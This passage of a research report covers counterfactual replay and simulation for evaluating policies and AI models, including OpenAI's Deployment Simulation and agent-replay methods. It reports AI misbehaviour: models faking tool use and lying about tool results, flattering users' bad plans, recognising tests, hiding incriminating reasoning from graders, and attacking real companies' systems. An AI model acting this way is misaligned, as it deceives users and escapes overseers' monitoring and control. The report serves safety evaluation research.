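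Finally, the team simulated the new policy for every product in Study 1, including those that had stayed on the old one. The simulation matched real outcomes better for products that had run under the new policy. Part of this gap is unavoidable because, for the other products, a simulation of one policy is being compared with the results of another, so the gap doesn't establish how much less accurate the simulator is for a policy nobody has run. It does show that a simulator's accuracy under one policy doesn't necessarily hold under others.

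### Download speeds that depend on the old algorithm

In video streaming, engineers have long replayed a condition that looks external but partly reflects the old policy. A streaming player downloads a video in chunks of about two seconds and keeps a buffer of video that it has not yet shown. Before each chunk, an algorithm chooses the picture quality. Higher quality means a larger chunk and a longer download, and if the buffer runs out, the video stalls. To test a new algorithm, engineers commonly replay the download speeds from earlier sessions. Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues (2022), in *CausalSim*, write one step of such a replay as

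bₜ₊₁ = max(0, bₜ − sₜ / cₜ) + T

where b is the number of seconds of video in the buffer, s is the size of the chunk, c is the recorded download speed and T is the length of the chunk in seconds.

Suppose a viewer has 5 seconds of video in the buffer and the old algorithm chooses a small chunk of 2 megabits. The download takes 1 second, so the log records a speed of 2 megabits per second. A new algorithm would have chosen a 12-megabit chunk, which would take 6 seconds to download at the recorded speed, so the video would stall for 1 second.

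But suppose the connection can really carry 4 megabits per second, and every download loses half a second while it gets up to speed. The small chunk then takes 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 second, as recorded. The large one takes 0.5 + 3 = 3.5 seconds and doesn't cause a stall.

| | Old algorithm, as recorded | New algorithm, predicted by replay | New algorithm, real result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunk size (megabits) | 2 | 12 | 12 |
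| Speed (megabits per second) | 2 | 2 | 3.4 |
| Download time (seconds) | 1 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Stall (seconds) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Buffer afterwards (seconds) | 6 | 2 | 3.5 |

Real connections behave roughly like this, because the sender starts slowly and speeds up until it reaches the network's capacity. Small chunks finish before the connection reaches full speed, so the recorded speed depends on both the network and the old algorithm's choices.

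The resulting error favours whatever the old algorithm did. If it was cautious and chose small chunks, the log contains low speeds, and replay overestimates how likely higher quality is to cause stalls. Alomar and colleagues showed this in a synthetic streaming environment by training new algorithms on sessions recorded with a cautious one. The algorithms trained with ordinary replay used about 200 kilobits per second less than an algorithm trained in the environment itself. This is close to a self-confirming equilibrium, because the old algorithm's caution produces data that seem to justify it.

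Real data from Puffer, a video service that researchers use for experiments, show the same dependence. Puffer assigns each viewing session to an algorithm at random, so every algorithm should get the same mix of connections. If download speeds were exogenous, their distribution would be the same under each algorithm, but it clearly differed between the two that the researchers compared. The Amazon team applied the same test to demand and lead times.

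### Inferring the network behind the speeds

CausalSim replaces the assumption that speeds are exogenous with a weaker one. It treats the recorded speed m as the result of the algorithm's action a and hidden network conditions u, such as the capacity of the connection and the number of other people using it:

mₜ = F(aₜ, uₜ)

Only u has to be exogenous. A video player's choice of picture quality affects the speed it gets but has no real effect on the capacity of the cable. The method estimates u for every chunk in the log, then calculates the speed the new algorithm's choice would have produced under the same u.

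A small example shows how to estimate a speed the log does not record, assuming that speed is a chunk-size factor multiplied by a network factor. In a randomised trial, one algorithm always picks small chunks and averages 2 megabits per second, while another always picks large ones and averages 3. Since both ran on the same networks on average, the ratio of 1.5 must come from the chunk size. A session that ran at 1.6 megabits per second with small chunks would therefore have run at 2.4 with large ones.

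Alomar and colleagues prove that this idea extends to more complicated relationships if their structure is simple enough and the trial includes enough different algorithms. At least one algorithm in the trial must also have taken each action, so the overlap requirement applies to the whole set of policies in the trial rather than to a single deployed policy. The proof can therefore cover a new algorithm that combines those actions in a new way, but not one that takes an action no algorithm in the trial has tried.

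The practical version replaces the multiplication with three neural networks, so it loses the mathematical guarantee. The extractor estimates the hidden conditions from the action and the recorded speed. The discriminator predicts from that estimate which algorithm was running. The predictor calculates the next buffer level from the estimate, the current buffer level and any chosen action.

Training alternates between two steps. The first improves the discriminator. The second trains the predictor to reduce its error and adjusts the extractor to minimise

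prediction error − κ × discriminator error

where κ sets how much the second term counts. The minus sign rewards the extractor for estimates that make the discriminator fail. Random assignment means that true network conditions contain no information about which algorithm was running, so if the discriminator can identify the algorithm, its influence is still in the estimate. The prediction error keeps the extractor from producing meaningless noise, which would also defeat the discriminator. After training, the discriminator gave almost exactly the same predictions whichever algorithm had been running.

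Making u independent of the policy does not settle what would have happened in a single case. Models A and B in the previous section also met this condition, yet they gave different results for the same disappointed user. The small streaming example avoids this problem because it uses multiplication, so a connection that is faster than another with small chunks is also faster with large ones. That is a sensible assumption about networks but, like monotonicity, it is much less safe for people.

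### Predictions and a live test

To test CausalSim, the researchers used more than 230,000 Puffer sessions from July 2020 to June 2021. They left out all of one algorithm's data and predicted its results from sessions that used the others. They compared CausalSim with ordinary replay and with a neural network trained to predict the next buffer level from the recorded speed.

| Method | Error in predicted stall rate |
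|---|---|
| CausalSim | 2–28% |
| Ordinary replay | 49–68% |
| Neural network using recorded speeds | 29–187% |

The neural network did badly because it also took the recorded speed as given. A more flexible model of the player does not help if the old algorithm has already influenced its input. When the old and new algorithms made similar choices, however, all three methods predicted buffer levels well, and the neural network was sometimes slightly better than CausalSim. CausalSim also misranked two algorithms that performed nearly equally.

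A live test provides the stronger evidence. An algorithm called BOLA1 had stalled 82% more than a rival called BBA on Puffer, and the researchers suspected that its settings were poor. They evaluated more than 150 variants of the two algorithms in simulation over two days, then chose a new version of BOLA1 to run on real viewers. Ordinary replay predicted that this version would stall 1.34 times as much as BBA, while CausalSim predicted about 0.63 times as much. It actually stalled 0.7 times as much.

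CausalSim correctly predicted that the new version would be an improvement, but ordinary replay predicted the opposite. A team relying on ordinary replay would have rejected the new version and could not have discovered the mistake from its logs. The live test covered only one new version, and the researchers compared the ratio of stall rates between algorithms instead of the exact rates because Puffer's viewers or networks had changed since the data was collected.

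CausalSim must infer an underlying condition that the policy does not affect. The researchers note that it would not work for a change in how data travel across the internet, because a new route brings different network conditions. In other settings, it makes replay possible where reusing the recorded measurements would be meaningless. For example, the time a job takes on a fast computer cannot be used as its time on a slow one, but the job's size, which CausalSim infers, is the same on both. In a synthetic test with eight servers of different speeds, CausalSim's median error in predicting processing times was 24%, compared with 124% for a standard neural network.

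### Recorded traffic that cannot react

Developers of self-driving cars also replay logs, in which the recorded conditions include other drivers. The tested car follows a new policy while the surrounding cars repeat their recorded movements. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes a widely used collection of recorded drives and a simulator called nuPlan, calls the surrounding cars non-reactive agents. The replay recreates the original traffic almost perfectly as long as the tested car stays close to the recorded route and speed.

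The assumption also nearly holds for a very short time after the tested car does something new. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, restrict their analysis to roughly the first second, because drivers need about that long to notice a change and respond. For example, a car that pulled out of a side street in the recording would still have pulled out if the tested car had started accelerating a moment earlier.

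After that, the replayed drivers behave as if they could not see the tested car. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *AETHER* by testing four driving systems in reconstructed scenes, once with replayed traffic and once with traffic that could react. The reactive cars followed their recorded paths and speeds until something blocked them, and then braked. Across 656 pairs of runs, the number of runs with a collision that was not the tested car's fault fell from 195 with replayed traffic to 9 with reactive traffic. The number with a collision that was its fault rose from 113 to 139, a difference small enough to be chance.

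Under replay, 98% of the collisions that were not the tested car's fault were rear-end collisions. Only 6% followed hard braking. Usually, a replayed car kept to its recorded speed and hit a vehicle that was no longer where it had been in the recording. The four systems ranked in the same order in both kinds of traffic, although neighbouring systems were too close to tell apart. Replay may therefore be useful for comparing driving systems even when its collision rates are far too high.

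In *Apollo World* (2026), Baidu reports a similar pattern for its robotaxi software. When the traffic was fixed, 92.3% of ordinary scenes ended without a collision, compared with 98.9% when simulated drivers could react. But the second figure depends on how the simulated drivers behave, because drivers who are more careful than real people would make a driving system look safer. Baidu trained its simulated drivers partly with penalties for collisions, which cut their own collision rate from 1.51% to 0.60% but made their movements slightly less like the recorded ones.

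The assertiveness of the simulated drivers also has a large effect. In one set of dense-traffic scenes, the tested car's collision rate was 2.1% with the most conservative drivers, 3.8% with the default ones and 15.6% with the most aggressive. A developer who replaces fixed traffic with reactive traffic no longer assumes that other drivers never react, but has to make an assumption about how they react.

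Some researchers use fixed traffic, which doesn't react to the car being trained or tested. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses reactive traffic for training but fixed traffic for testing, because with reactive traffic the results would depend on the accuracy of the traffic model as well as the quality of the tested system. *DriveMLP* (2026) trains in fixed traffic because it scores a car by its distance from the path a human driver took, and that path is a poor guide once other drivers have changed their behaviour. Fixed traffic makes tests repeatable, but it doesn't remove the problem of an inaccurate traffic model, since traffic that never reacts is itself a model, and usually a bad one once the tested car leaves its recorded path.

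Replaying the original human drive in a simulator is a useful check on its traffic model. The drive took place among real people, so a sound simulator should not make it look much worse than it was. In *CaRL* (2025), recorded human drives score 93.5 out of 100 with fixed traffic, but only 80.3 among reactive cars that follow simple rules. In *nuPlan-R* (2025), Peng, Yao and colleagues found that human drives scored 75.9 among rule-based cars and 94.3 among cars controlled by a model trained on real traffic. The rule-based cars respond mainly to the vehicle directly ahead and often fail to cooperate at junctions, so they create conflicts that the real drivers avoided.

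This check can expose a bad traffic model, but passing it is weak evidence that the model is good, because the human driver stays on the recorded path. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 2,636 situations in which the tested car departs from its recorded path and others need to respond. With fixed traffic, 83% of these situations led to a collision. The best learned traffic models reduced the average number of cars at fault for hitting the tested car from 0.98 per situation to about 0.14.

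Three of those models had imitated the recordings closely. When they controlled every car, including the tested one, the average was about 0.01, but it rose more than tenfold when the tested car followed its own path. Part of the increase came from the models no longer being able to steer the tested car away from trouble. But the models had also learned from drivers responding to the original car, so the new path created situations outside their training data. Models that imitated the recordings better did not reliably react better to the new path. One model matched the recordings more closely than its predecessor but responded slightly worse.

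### Which parts of a conversation could be exogenous

In each of these cases, the safest things to replay are those that happen before anyone responds to the policy. Customer demand is nearly independent of the policy, although it differed slightly between Amazon's two groups. Drivers' behaviour is nearly independent for about a second. After that, drivers respond to the system under test, but the recording contains their responses to the old policy.

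For the advice assistant, a user's opening message is the recorded condition least likely to depend on the policy. A first-time user who plans to pay off the low-interest loan would have brought the same plan under either policy. This is less certain for returning users, who may have come back because the assistant agreed with them last time, or may have learned to ask for agreement.

Everything the user writes after the assistant's first reply is endogenous, because it can depend on that reply. A user who is told that their plan is good might ask how to set up the payments. If a developer replaces the assistant's agreement with a correction but keeps the recorded follow-up, the user appears to ignore the correction and ask how to carry out the plan anyway. The correction would look useless because the recorded user can't react to it, just as replayed cars can't react to a car that has slowed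 down and drive into the back of it.

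## Re-running AI models from saved conversations and saved states

Deployment Simulation, a method OpenAI published in June 2026, cuts a recorded conversation just before one of the assistant's replies and has a candidate model write that reply. It ignores everything the user wrote afterwards, which avoids the problem that a recorded user can't react to a new reply. OpenAI uses the method to forecast, before releasing a model, how often it will misbehave in ordinary use.

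### Regenerating one reply

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Sample conversations. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the deployed model, and keep each conversation up to and including that message. The part that remains is called the prefix.
2. Regenerate the reply. Give the prefix to the candidate model and let it write what comes next.
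3. Audit. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Forecast. Have another model grade every reply for each kind of misbehaviour, using fixed instructions. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. Validate. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

For a candidate model X and a deployed model Y, the forecast for behaviour c is

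r(X → Y) = Σₕ p(h) · P(X's reply to h shows c)

where h is a prefix and p(h) is its share of the prefixes from Y's conversations. The candidate writes its own replies, so this calculation doesn't need overlap. The method works without users' reactions because a grader can judge each of these behaviours from the reply and the reasoning behind it.

The team analysed about 1.3 million de-identified conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about what a tool had returned. The team forecast GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour from conversations with GPT-5.2. It improved its simulation after GPT-5.4's release, but froze the final forecasts before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. The forecasts for earlier releases were retrospective.

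### How the forecasts compared with real use

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler ways of forecasting. One used Challenging Prompts, a collection of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI already used this collection in its published safety reports. The other assumed that every rate would stay the same as it was for the previous model.

The comparison with Challenging Prompts covers nine categories of disallowed content across three releases. In 13 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content, for which it recorded no failures by any model and so could not indicate a direction. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 out of 10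 and Challenging Prompts in 7 out of 10, a much less decisive gap. Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes.

Forecasting the size of a rate is harder. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was a factor of 1.5, so if a behaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. The errors for GPT-5.4 varied widely around that median, as these four categories show.

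| Flagged replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The team preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would predict rates better than assuming no change. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). Many rates had barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so the old rate was already a good forecast and the simulation mostly added error.

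The simulation's estimate was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This is weaker support for the simulation than it may seem, because using the old rate means forecasting no change, which is bound to do badly in categories selected for having changed. A developer also can't know before release which categories will change that much.

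The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The behaviour was forecast to almost disappear, but it became three times as common, which was 21 times the forecast rate.

The audit in step three had more success with the same behaviour, calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. When the researchers later audited a simulated release of that model, they found that the audit would have caught the behaviour before the real release. It was the only significant new form of misalignment they knew of in this period, so the result is based on one fairly common behaviour. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. It would therefore probably miss a catastrophic failure that rare.

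### Separating two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because the saved conversations differ from those the new model will have. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, Williams and colleagues could separate these errors by also re-running it on its own conversations:

forecast / real rate = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / real rate]

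The first ratio measures conversation fidelity, because its two sides use the same model and simulated environment and differ only in the source of the conversations. The second ratio measures environment fidelity, because it compares the same model in simulation and in real use. The two errors can partly or fully cancel. If one ratio is 2 and the other is 0.5, the forecast is exactly right even though each ratio is off by a factor of 2.

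The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference, which they have since fixed, between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software behind ChatGPT.

This also helps explain why the forecasts of direction were more reliable than the forecasts of size. The direction comes from comparing two simulated rates, so an error that affects both models equally cancels out. The simulated rate of hateful content was too low for both models, but it rose from 14.3 to 25.1 per 100,000 while the real rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0.

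The conversation error was small, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related models, and the researchers warn that the error may be larger for a new model with very different capabilities. Conversations also change for reasons unrelated to the model. In a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next, although updates to the models' standing instructions may account for some of that. The researchers suggest sampling only the most recent conversations.

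### Whether the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Many safety tests use invented scenarios that are easy to recognise as tests, whereas a prefix from a real conversation contains what a user actually wrote. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 in real use, in a simulated deployment and in tests designed to provoke scheming or cheating.

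| Measure | Real use | Simulated deployment | Scheming and cheating tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classifies the record as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% |
| The model's reasoning considers how others grade or oversee it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62–76% |

The simulated deployment was far closer to real use than the tests were. But a model might still be able to tell a simulated conversation from a real one, even though the averages for the two sets are similar. The classifier relied mainly on obvious features such as exam-style questions, which are equally common in both sets because the same kinds of users wrote the messages. A model might detect subtler differences, such as a tool that behaves oddly.

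All three rates were slightly lower in simulation. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggested that the difference arises because tool errors and other surprises make models suspect a test. If so, a model could be less suspicious in a simulation that has fewer faults than the real product.

Two of the three measures also depend on the model writing down its suspicions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that this newer model is better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. For such models, a low rate of stated suspicion is weaker evidence that the model believes the situation is real. The graders that look for deception have the same weakness because they also read the model's reasoning.

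### Public conversations in place of private ones

Outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Results from WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

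*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) looks more closely at where this works. When given WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use, even though the older models in the original conversations predate that behaviour. A saved conversation can therefore reveal a fault that its original assistant did not have. In the six categories most closely tied to tool use, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, forecast errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. WildChat contains few conversations that involve tool use.

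Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the graders, the average error for misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled, which makes sense because a confident reply looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

### Simulating the tools

An agent that writes software can be harder to re-run than a chat reply because it may run hundreds of commands, each with a result that depends on files and services outside the conversation. Rebuilding all of them is often impractical, and letting an unreleased model use the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. A sandbox prevents this only if it is properly isolated. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into real companies' systems because test environments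 were mistakenly connected to the internet.

Williams and colleagues had a second language model write the results that the tools would have returned. They worked with about 120,000 recorded tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. On its own, the tool simulator was easy to spot, so they gave it four aids:

- The original record of the task. An identical command can return the identical result, including any temporary failure.
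- A copy of the code as it stood at the time. The simulator can run commands on this copy in a sealed container and report what happens.
- A searchable collection of real tool results from other tasks, which shows what such results normally look like.
- Access to network services that lets it read information but not change anything.

To measure realism, the researchers showed another model the shared beginning of a task and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. Without the aids, it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, it did so 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

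That result depends on the judge. Both the judge and the tool simulator were based on GPT-5.4, and the team adjusted their instructions over eight rounds, so a different judge might have found differences that this one missed. A plausible tool result can also be false. The simulator might produce a believable error message for a command that would have worked, and the agent would then spend its next steps fixing a nonexistent problem.

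In a second, more direct check of the forecasts, the team re-ran GPT-5.4 on its own recorded tasks with simulated tools. Its rates of misalignment were about the same as in real use, although OpenAI says they were only just within the margins of error. The team also ran GPT-5.5 on the same kind of tasks before its release and found it more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. OpenAI has since used a simulation with more than 54,000 Codex tasks to assess GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says the model received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

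The original record is most useful when the new model follows much the same path as the old one. If the new model opens different files or calls a different service, the record doesn't contain the results, and the simulator has to rely on its other aids. This brings back part of the overlap problem, because the new model can take any action but the recorded tool results cover only the actions the old model took.

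### Forking a saved state

When an environment runs entirely on computers that the researchers control, they can save its state and return to it. They can then run the tools for real instead of inventing their results. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls a sandbox forkable if any fixed sequence of actions, up to a chosen length, gives the same distribution of results from the restored state as from the original.

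One method uses forks to train software agents. The usual training signal is whether the finished code passes its tests, which doesn't show which of the agent's many steps helped. This method picks up to four steps in each completed task, restores the state before each one, and has the agent take a different action and continue to the end. The original step's credit is the original result minus the new one, so if the original attempt passed (1) and the alternative failed (0), the step gets a credit of 1.

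This raised the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark, from 36.7% to 41.7% with equal time on the same hardware. The researchers first removed training tasks that gave inconsistent results when repeated, so the gain applies to environments that are easy to restore.

One comparison is a noisy measure of a step's value, because the agent's later choices also vary at random. Running many comparisons for every step would be expensive. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, combine cheap predictions with a random sample of real forks. They work with agents that search documents to answer questions. For each step, a model trained on earlier data predicts the credit d. The system then runs the fork with a known probability q and, if it does, observes a difference D between the two results. The estimate is

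d if the system doesn't run the fork, and d + (D − d) / q if it does.

Suppose the predicted credit is 0.1, the system runs one fork in four, and the real difference would be 1. Three times out of four the estimate is 0.1, and once it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.7. The average is 1, which matches the real difference. As with reweighted logs, the estimate is right on average but can be far off in a single case when q is small. In a test environment where the researchers could calculate the true credits, adding forks cut the typical error from 0.116 to 0.067.

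An action's credit depends on the alternative action and on the agent that finishes the task. A search gets no credit if the alternative was an equally good search, even if the agent needed one of them to answer the question. A correction from the advice assistant might look valuable compared with flattery but worthless compared with a more tactful correction.

### Replacing one action and running a placebo

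Suppose an agent fails, and a developer restores an earlier state, changes one action and sees the agent succeed. The change may not have caused the success, because the agent might have succeeded on a second try anyway. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) controls for this with a placebo.

Their benchmark simulates the back office of an online shop, where an AI worker handles refunds, recalls and damaged stock. Another model reads the record of a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The program restores the state just before that step by repeating every earlier action, and checks that each result matches the original byte for byte. It then carries out the replacement and lets the same worker finish the job, five times in all. For the placebo, it restores the same state and repeats the worker's original action, also five times. The score, called causal repair, is

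share of successes after the replacement − share of successes after the original action

In one run, the worker had failed because a required e-mail to a customer was missing or incomplete. Seven models proposed a new e-mail at step 43, after which the worker succeeded five times out of five. With the original e-mail it succeeded once in five, so these repairs scored 80 percentage points. Another model changed a refund one step earlier, and the worker failed all five times. With the placebo at that step, the worker had succeeded three times, so the proposal scored −60. Without the placebo for comparison, the proposal would have seemed useless rather than possibly harmful. However, with only five runs on each side, a single run changes a score by 20 points, so the averages are much more reliable than the scores for individual cases.

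Canale and Soulis kept only failures from which the worker rarely recovered when restarted at its first irreversible action. Even so, when they ran a placebo that repeated the original action at randomly chosen steps, the worker succeeded 27.7% of the time. An evaluation without a placebo would have credited those successes to whichever model proposed a change. Grok 4.7 had the highest average repair of the 13 models tested, at 51.3 points, but no difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

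A successful repair doesn't necessarily identify the original mistake, because a later action can sometimes undo an earlier error. Hindsight can also improve repairs. GPT-6.1 Sol's repairs averaged 45.2 points when it knew that a run had failed and could read all of it, but 30.6 when it had to watch the same runs unfold and decide when to step in. For the other three models that did both tasks, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

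Re-running GPT-5.4 on its own conversations serves a similar purpose to the placebo in Deployment Simulation. Both repeat the original behaviour through the replay machinery to find out how much of any observed difference the machinery causes.

### When identical snapshots diverge from the original run

A replay can diverge from the original run even when the restored copies are identical, so checking the copies is not enough to validate it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) showed this in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, restored each state five times, and had a fixed script continue from it. The copies had identical digital fingerprints, and the five continuations agreed with one another in all 24 cases. But they differed from the original run in 9 cases when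 tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

The snapshots had not saved the run's position in its stream of random numbers. A computer usually produces such numbers from a starting value, called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Suppose the original run had used 40 numbers by the time of the snapshot. Its next tool call would depend on the 41st, but a copy that restarted from the same seed would use the first. All five copies would do this, so they would agree with one another and differ from the original.

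When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the position in the random-number stream and restored it along with everything else, all 24 cases matched the original run. Restarting with the same seed and repeating every recorded action also worked, because this used up the same random numbers. ReplayRCA also rebuilds its states by repeating actions, and its environment has no random tool failures.

The problem was not visible in the final results because the script retried each failed call until it worked, so every run ended with the same grade. The experiment used no language model, so it does not show whether such differences would change what a real agent does. There is some reason to expect they would, since Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour.

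Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that researchers publish a replay certificate, a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and a separate, unaltered reference run. Researchers need an exact match, including the random events, to determine what would have happened in one particular run, but to find out what happens on average, they need only the same distribution of results in restored and original runs. The random failures can then differ from the original ones, provided each continuation gets its own stream of them. Five continuations that share one stream all have the same tool failures, so they provide less information than five independent runs.

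Exact replay may be impossible for models hosted on another company's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with identical seeds to one such service, and none of the four replies they could compare matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 replies matched. For hosted models, researchers may have to run many continuations and compare the averages.

One intrusion that Anthropic investigated shows the risk of relying on a single run. An internal research model stopped its attack after realising that its target was real. When Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the record, it usually carried on attacking. The company concluded that the original outcome may have been luck rather than good judgement.

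Anthropic also used replay with another model, Claude Mythos 5, which had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, to test whether this stated belief explained its behavior. The researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, then re-ran the model from there. It acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The stated belief therefore does not fully explain what the model did. Reading the original record could not have shown this, because it contains only one version of the evidence.

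### Saved conversations as a test of entrenched behaviour

For the advice assistant, a developer could collect saved messages in which users describe a mistaken plan, have a candidate model reply, and count how often it corrects them. But the count wouldn't measure how users react to the corrections, so the mistaken 40% estimate in case one would remain untested.

The developer also has to know what to look for. Deployment Simulation's audit searches for new kinds of misbehaviour in the candidate, so it could miss an entrenched habit that the candidate shares with its predecessors. None of OpenAI's 20 categories covers agreeing with an ordinary bad plan; the closest concern delusional beliefs and emotional dependence. Checking the forecasts after release would not expose the gap, because the same graders produce both the forecast and the real rate. If they don't count flattery as a fault,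 the two figures can match perfectly however often the assistant flatters users.

The earlier model also shaped the saved conversations. Suppose each conversation has two turns, and the candidate endorses a bad plan in 10% of its first replies. In the second turn, it endorses the plan 60% of the time if the first reply did so, and 10% of the time if the first reply was a correction. The earlier model always endorses the plan, so every saved second turn follows an endorsement. The simulation would forecast an average endorsement rate of (10% + 60%) / 2 = 35%.

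After release, the candidate's second replies would follow its own first replies, only 10% of which would endorse the plan. It would therefore endorse the plan in 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 10% = 15% of second replies, and in 12.5% of replies overall. The saved conversations would have made the candidate look much more like the deployed assistant than it is. This error would grow with the difference between the two, so the test would be least accurate for the candidates most likely to drop the old habit.

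The small conversation error for GPT-5.4 doesn't rule this out, because that model replaced a closely related one. The WildChat results are also only limited evidence against it. Those conversations were with much older models, but about two thirds of the sample had at most two user messages, so the earlier assistant had little opportunity to influence what users wrote. Developers can reduce the problem by reporting results for opening messages separately.

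OpenAI lists as a major concern that even opening messages may change as users get used to a new model. The company reports that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve its forecasts of misbehaviour rates in early experiments, but it was not forecasting how people respond to being treated differently. To estimate a user's response to a correction, the developer needs a simulated user who can continue the conversation.

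## Building simulated users and simulated populations

A user simulator is a rule that produces a user's next reaction from what has happened so far. In symbols,

rₜ ~ g( · | k, hₜ, aₜ )

where k describes the user, h is the interaction so far, a is the system's latest action and r is the reaction, which may be a click, a rating or a whole message. Balog and Zhai (2024), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, give a similar definition, with the user's task and the system's interface as further inputs. To run a test, a program lets the candidate policy act, draws a reaction from g, adds both to the history and repeats.

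A simulated user, unlike a recorded one, can respond to actions the deployed policy never took. The source of those responses depends on how the developer built the simulator.

### Where a simulated reaction comes from

The simplest simulators follow hand-written rules, such as "pick the top item" or "approve 40% of corrections". They react to an untried action however the designer assumed users would, so a developer who sets the approval rate to 40% will measure 40%. They are most useful for studying the system rather than the user, because the researcher knows exactly what the simulated user wants.

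A statistical simulator is a model fitted to logs. It might predict approval from the topic, the length of the reply and whether the reply corrects the user. For an untried action, it extends the patterns in the log in a way that depends on the form of the model. If the advice assistant never corrected anyone, many common fitting methods would give the "corrects the user" term a weight of zero, since the data don't support any other value. The simulator would then predict 70% approval for corrections, the same as for agreement, although nobody has measured approval for corrections.

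A language model can play a user if it receives a persona, a goal and the conversation so far. Much of its knowledge comes from its training text. People often contradict each other about money in that text, for example, so the model can write a plausible reaction to a correction about money that the deployed assistant never made. Developers can add to this knowledge by fine-tuning the model or by putting evidence in the prompt. *TRACER* (2026) fine-tunes a small model to converse like real users, and *Lost in Delusion* (2026) bases 30 personas on 40 sources about real people who developed or deepened delusions while talking to chatbots.

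The prompt can also override what the model has learned about how people behave. In one experiment in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), a language model plays users who give feedback to another model. Its prompt tells it to say only positive things and to accept refusals without objection. The model varies the wording of its feedback, but it approves because the prompt requires it to.

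A scripted account is an ordinary account on the live service that is operated by a program, so only the user is artificial and the system's responses are real. The user's behaviour comes from a hand-written rule or a real person's recorded history. Testers could use such an account to check whether the deployed advice assistant endorses a bad plan in some unusual situation, but not to learn how people would react to a correction.

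Balog and Zhai want simulators to be valid and interpretable. A valid simulator behaves like real users in similar situations, and an interpretable one lets researchers see why it reacted as it did and adjust it. The two aims often conflict, because a neural network may fit behaviour better than a rule but is harder to understand. *Verifiable User Simulation for Search and Recommendation Systems* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording the persona, the task instructions, the model version and every action. Researchers can then investigate whether an odd reaction came from a vague persona, an incomplete instruction or chance.

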